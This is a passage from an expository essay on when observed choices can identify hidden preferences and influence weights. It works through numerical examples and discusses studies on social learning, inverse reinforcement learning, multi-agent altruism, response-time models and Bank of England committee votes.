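One month of observation isn't enough. If the influencer features A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and the tenant picks A half the time, the tenant may be immune to influence and like both flats equally, or may have α = 0.5 and a personal taste that favours B, with p0(A) = 0.4.

Now the influencer changes and the tenant's taste does not. Multiplying both sides of the formula by the denominator and subtracting the first month from the second removes p0, which leaves

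P2 − P1 = α · [q2 − q1 + (1 − s2)·P2 − (1 − s1)·P1]

The observer can see everything except α. Suppose that in the second month the influencer features B 60 per cent of the time and the penthouse 40 per cent, and the tenant chooses A 25 per cent of the time, down from 50 per cent. The left side is −0.25 and the bracket is −0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 − 0 = −0.5, so α is 0.5. Substituting this into the first month's formula gives p0(A) = 0.4. An observer who ignored the penthouse and divided −0.25 by −0.6 would have estimated α at 0.42.

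The two months must differ in a way that would change the tenant's choices if the influencer had an effect. If the influencer had instead featured A 20 per cent of the time and the penthouse 80 per cent, the tenant would still have chosen A half the time. Both sides of the equation would be zero, and any α up to 0.83 would fit. An observer might conclude from the unchanged choices that the influencer has no effect, when this change could not have revealed one.

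Small contrasts between exposures are nearly as bad. Ye works through an example with three exposures and 60 choices under each, and estimates α at 0.41. The exposures differ by at most 15 percentage points for any option, and the standard error is about 0.3, so the estimate hardly distinguishes strong influence from none. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 2,300 choices per exposure. A third exposure provides a check, since every pair of exposures should give the same α. However, the equation does not account for other changes between the months. If a new tram line made B more attractive to both the influencer and the tenant, the observer would mistake the tram's effect for influence.

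When people influence one another, their opinions often converge and stop changing, which makes the weights hard to identify. *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2019) studies people who estimate something that keeps changing, such as demand for a crop. Each person's estimate is a weighted sum of their neighbours' previous estimates and a private signal about the current state. New signals keep the estimates changing, so an observer can regress each person's estimate on everyone's previous estimates and on the true state. The coefficients give the weights, and a weight of zero normally means that one person doesn't observe the other.

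Dasaratha and colleagues sketch this method without applying it to data. It requires constant weights, a known rate at which the old state fades, and an observer who eventually learns the true state, as someone studying inflation forecasters would. They also claim that standard regression methods recover the weights even when people's estimates are recorded with error, but ordinary regression underestimates a neighbour's weight when that neighbour's estimates contain recording errors. With one neighbour, if the errors have a quarter of the variance that remains in the neighbour's true estimate once the state is accounted for, the estimated weight is only 80 per cent of the true weight. This could be corrected by using the neighbour's estimate from one period earlier as an instrument, which is a variable that predicts the true estimate but not the recording error.

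### Different surroundings and different company

An agent that plans ahead chooses an action partly for its own sake and partly for where it leads. Suppose a tenant at a corner can go left to a bakery or right to a park, and the walk ends at either place. The tenant is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and turns left 82 per cent of the time, a log-odds of 1.5. This could be because the tenant likes the bakery or the left-hand street.

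Roadworks then swap the destinations, so that the left-hand street leads to the park. If the tenant now turns left 62 per cent of the time, the log-odds of turning left are 0.5. The average of the log-odds before and after the swap, 1.0, is the preference for the left-hand street, and half their difference, 0.5, is the discounted preference for the bakery. The arithmetic is the same as when the observer shows two flats in both orders.

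*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a general condition for identifying the reward of an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. In one environment, the agent's choice probabilities determine the reward except for one unknown number per state. Two environments with the same S states therefore leave 2S unknowns, but the reward must be the same in both, which gives an equation for every combination of state and action. If the environments differ enough for these equations to have rank 2S − 1, only a constant added to every reward remains unknown. A second environment adds nothing if every action leads to the same place as before and the discount factor is unchanged. Observing the agent under two different discount factors can also identify the reward, without a second set of transition probabilities.

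Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider perfectly rational agents, whose individual choices reveal less. They show that an observer who can set any transition probabilities can recover the value of each state up to scale and an added constant. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision. For example, the observer can offer the agent a choice between a certain visit to the bakery and a lottery between the agent's best and worst places. Each choice shows whether the bakery is worth more or less than the lottery, and adjusting the odds each time halves the remaining range of possible values. Ten such choices locate the bakery's value to within a thousandth of the distance between worst and best. Few observers have this much control, so Amin and Singh also show how to choose well from a fixed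 list of environments.

These results assume that rewards don't depend on where an action leads. The tenant's progress signal, d − 0.9d′, does, and it cancels out in every street plan as long as γ is 0.9. If a snowfall doubled the time it takes to walk a block, γ would fall to 0.81 per block, so the signal would no longer cancel and its weight would begin to affect the tenant's route.

Other agents can also supply the variation. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) models an agent's total reward as its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others in its group. A positive λ represents altruism and a negative one spite. A cook who passes ingredients to a colleague may enjoy passing them or may care about the colleague's success. Suppose passing is worth 1.2 to her when one colleague gains 2 from it, and 0.3 when another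 gains 0.5. Then λ is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, and passing itself is worth nothing to her.

The colleagues' gains are unknown too, so the observer has to infer everyone's rewards together. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the observer can recover every λ exactly, and every agent's own reward up to a constant, by seeing each agent in two groups whose behaviour differs enough to meet a rank condition like the one above. The theorem assumes that the agents know one another's rewards, that each applies the same λ to all its colleagues, and that they play a noisy equilibrium with a known level of noise. Its statement omits another requirement, which is that the colleagues want something, because an agent's behaviour can't reveal how much it cares about a colleague who is indifferent to everything.

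In simulated three-player games, the main method's error in λ was 0.024 with data from four groups and 0.352 with data from one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The total amount of behaviour was the same, so the difference came from the variety of groups. But a second method, which assumed the exact equilibrium that had generated the data, had an error of only 0.040 with four groups and 0.059 with one. A correct model of the agents and a suitable prior can evidently replace much of the variety, though an observer of real people could not count on having that model.

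The distinction matters to anyone who uses the inferred rewards. In a simulated kitchen, Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the rewards of slightly spiteful cooks and then built a partner whose level of altruism they could choose. With data from all three pairings of cooks, the partner behaved almost exactly as it would have with the true rewards. An existing method, given data from one pairing, produced a partner that did not help its colleague when made more altruistic and sometimes did harm.

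### Response times and earlier samples

When there are few choices to observe, the observer can try to learn more from each one by timing it. Evidence-accumulation models describe a decision as a noisy running total that starts midway between two boundaries and ends at whichever it reaches first. The drift v is the average rate at which the total moves towards the boundary for the better flat, and it depends on the weights. The distance a between the boundaries represents caution. With noise of a standard size, the log-odds of picking the better flat are a·v, and the average decision time is a(2P − 1)/(2v), where P is the probability of picking it.

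Choices alone therefore reveal only the product of caution and drift, just as they reveal only w/T in the running model. Suppose one agent has caution a = 2 and drift v = 0.5 for some pair, so its log-odds are 1 and it takes 0.92 seconds on average. A second agent has log-odds of 2 for the same pair. If its weights are twice as large, it takes 0.76 seconds on average, but if it is twice as cautious, it takes 3.05 seconds. This comparison still assumes that both agents accumulate evidence with the same amount of noise.

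Response times can also help explain a lean towards the top flat. If the total starts nearer that flat's boundary, the lean is strongest in the fastest choices. If the evidence drifts steadily that way, it is the same in fast and slow choices.

These models are poorly identified when errors are rare. The observer then has only one distribution of response times, which includes an unknown amount of time for reading and clicking. An agent with a = 8, v = 2 and 0.30 seconds of reading and clicking takes 2.3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71 seconds. So does an agent with a = 5, v = 1.71 and 0.84 seconds of reading and clicking. Both pick the worse flat less than once in 5,000 choices, so the observer could distinguish them only by the exact shape of their response time distributions. If the flats were more closely matched, both agents would make more errors, and at different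 rates.

When data are scarce, researchers can also use an empirical prior, which is the distribution of a parameter in an earlier sample. Suppose the weight estimated from a tenant's choices is 1.6, with a standard error of 0.5, and weights in an earlier sample averaged 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The combined estimate is 1.16. It is probably closer to the truth than 1.6 if the tenant resembles the people in the sample, but it is an average in which their data count for nearly three quarters.

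Spektor and Kellen (2018) tested empirical priors, which are built from earlier parameter estimates, on models of learning and decision-making in *The Relative Merit of Empirical Priors in Non-identifiable and Sloppy Models*. They found that these priors did not reliably improve parameter recovery. The earlier estimates can be affected by the same trade-offs between parameters as the new ones, and the prior then carries the resulting errors into the new estimates.

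### Votes at the Bank of England

Outside the laboratory, an observer depends on circumstances to supply the variation. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members, who until 2016 voted every month on the interest rate. *Identifying Structural Models of Committee Decisions with Heterogeneous Tastes and Ideological Bias* (An and Tang, 2013) uses 1,608 of these votes, cast between 1998 and 2013, to separate two reasons for disagreement. Members may give different weights to inflation and economic growth, which An and Tang call tastes. They may also trust different forecasts. A member gives a weight of α to the committee's own forecasts and 1 − α to outside forecasts. An and Tang call α an "ideological bias", but it is an aggregation weight, not a constant lean towards high or low rates.

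In a simplified version with fixed tastes, a member's response to a change in the committee's inflation forecast is proportional to α times the weight on inflation. The response to the outsiders' inflation forecast is proportional to 1 − α times the same weight. The weight cancels from the ratio of the two responses, so if they are 0.6 and 0.2, α is 0.75. If the response to the committee's growth forecast is 0.3, the weight on growth is half the weight on inflation. If the forecasts always moved together, the observer could not separate these responses and so could not work out α or the relative weights.

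An and Tang let tastes vary from month to month and hold α fixed within each quarter. Outsiders' forecasts also stayed the same for a quarter, while the committee revised its own every month, so three consecutive votes show how strongly a member followed the revisions. But An and Tang list only quarterly forecasts for both sources in their data, so it is unclear how much of the monthly variation they measured.

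The argument also requires α to be independent of tastes and of the forecasts. The estimates allow α only three values: 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The probability of the highest value is 0.61 for internal members, who hold full-time posts at the Bank, and 0.55 for external members, with standard errors of about 0.10. In the published 2017 version, An and Tang describe the difference in ideological bias between the two groups as statistically insignificant. With standard errors this large, that is weak evidence that the groups trust the forecasts equally.

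An and Tang's model adds a concern for voting with the majority and measures members' tastes, meaning their weights on inflation and growth, relative to it. To make the tastes identifiable, they assume that a member's two weights are the same number plus separate random amounts whose distribution is already known. The votes therefore determine how much members care about the two targets together, compared with conformity. They can't show that external members care more about growth than internal members do, because the model gives both groups the same balance between the targets. An and Tang report some evidence that external members are less concerned with conformity, but the estimates for the two groups overlap heavily.

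### What no further choices can settle

An observer can check in advance whether more choices could help distinguish two rival settings of the parameters by working out what each setting predicts in every situation the observer could arrange. The useful situations are those where the predictions differ. If there are none, the observer needs another kind of evidence.

The couple whose satisfactions have no known scale fail this test. An observer could find their weights only by measuring each partner's satisfaction separately, on a common scale. The fully stubborn member of a discussion also fails it, so an observer would have to ask whose views that person respects.

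The chocolate bidder whose bids follow a random number is a harder case. Reading the bidder's decision procedure might show how the number affects the bid, but somebody would still have to decide whether its influence counts as a mistake.
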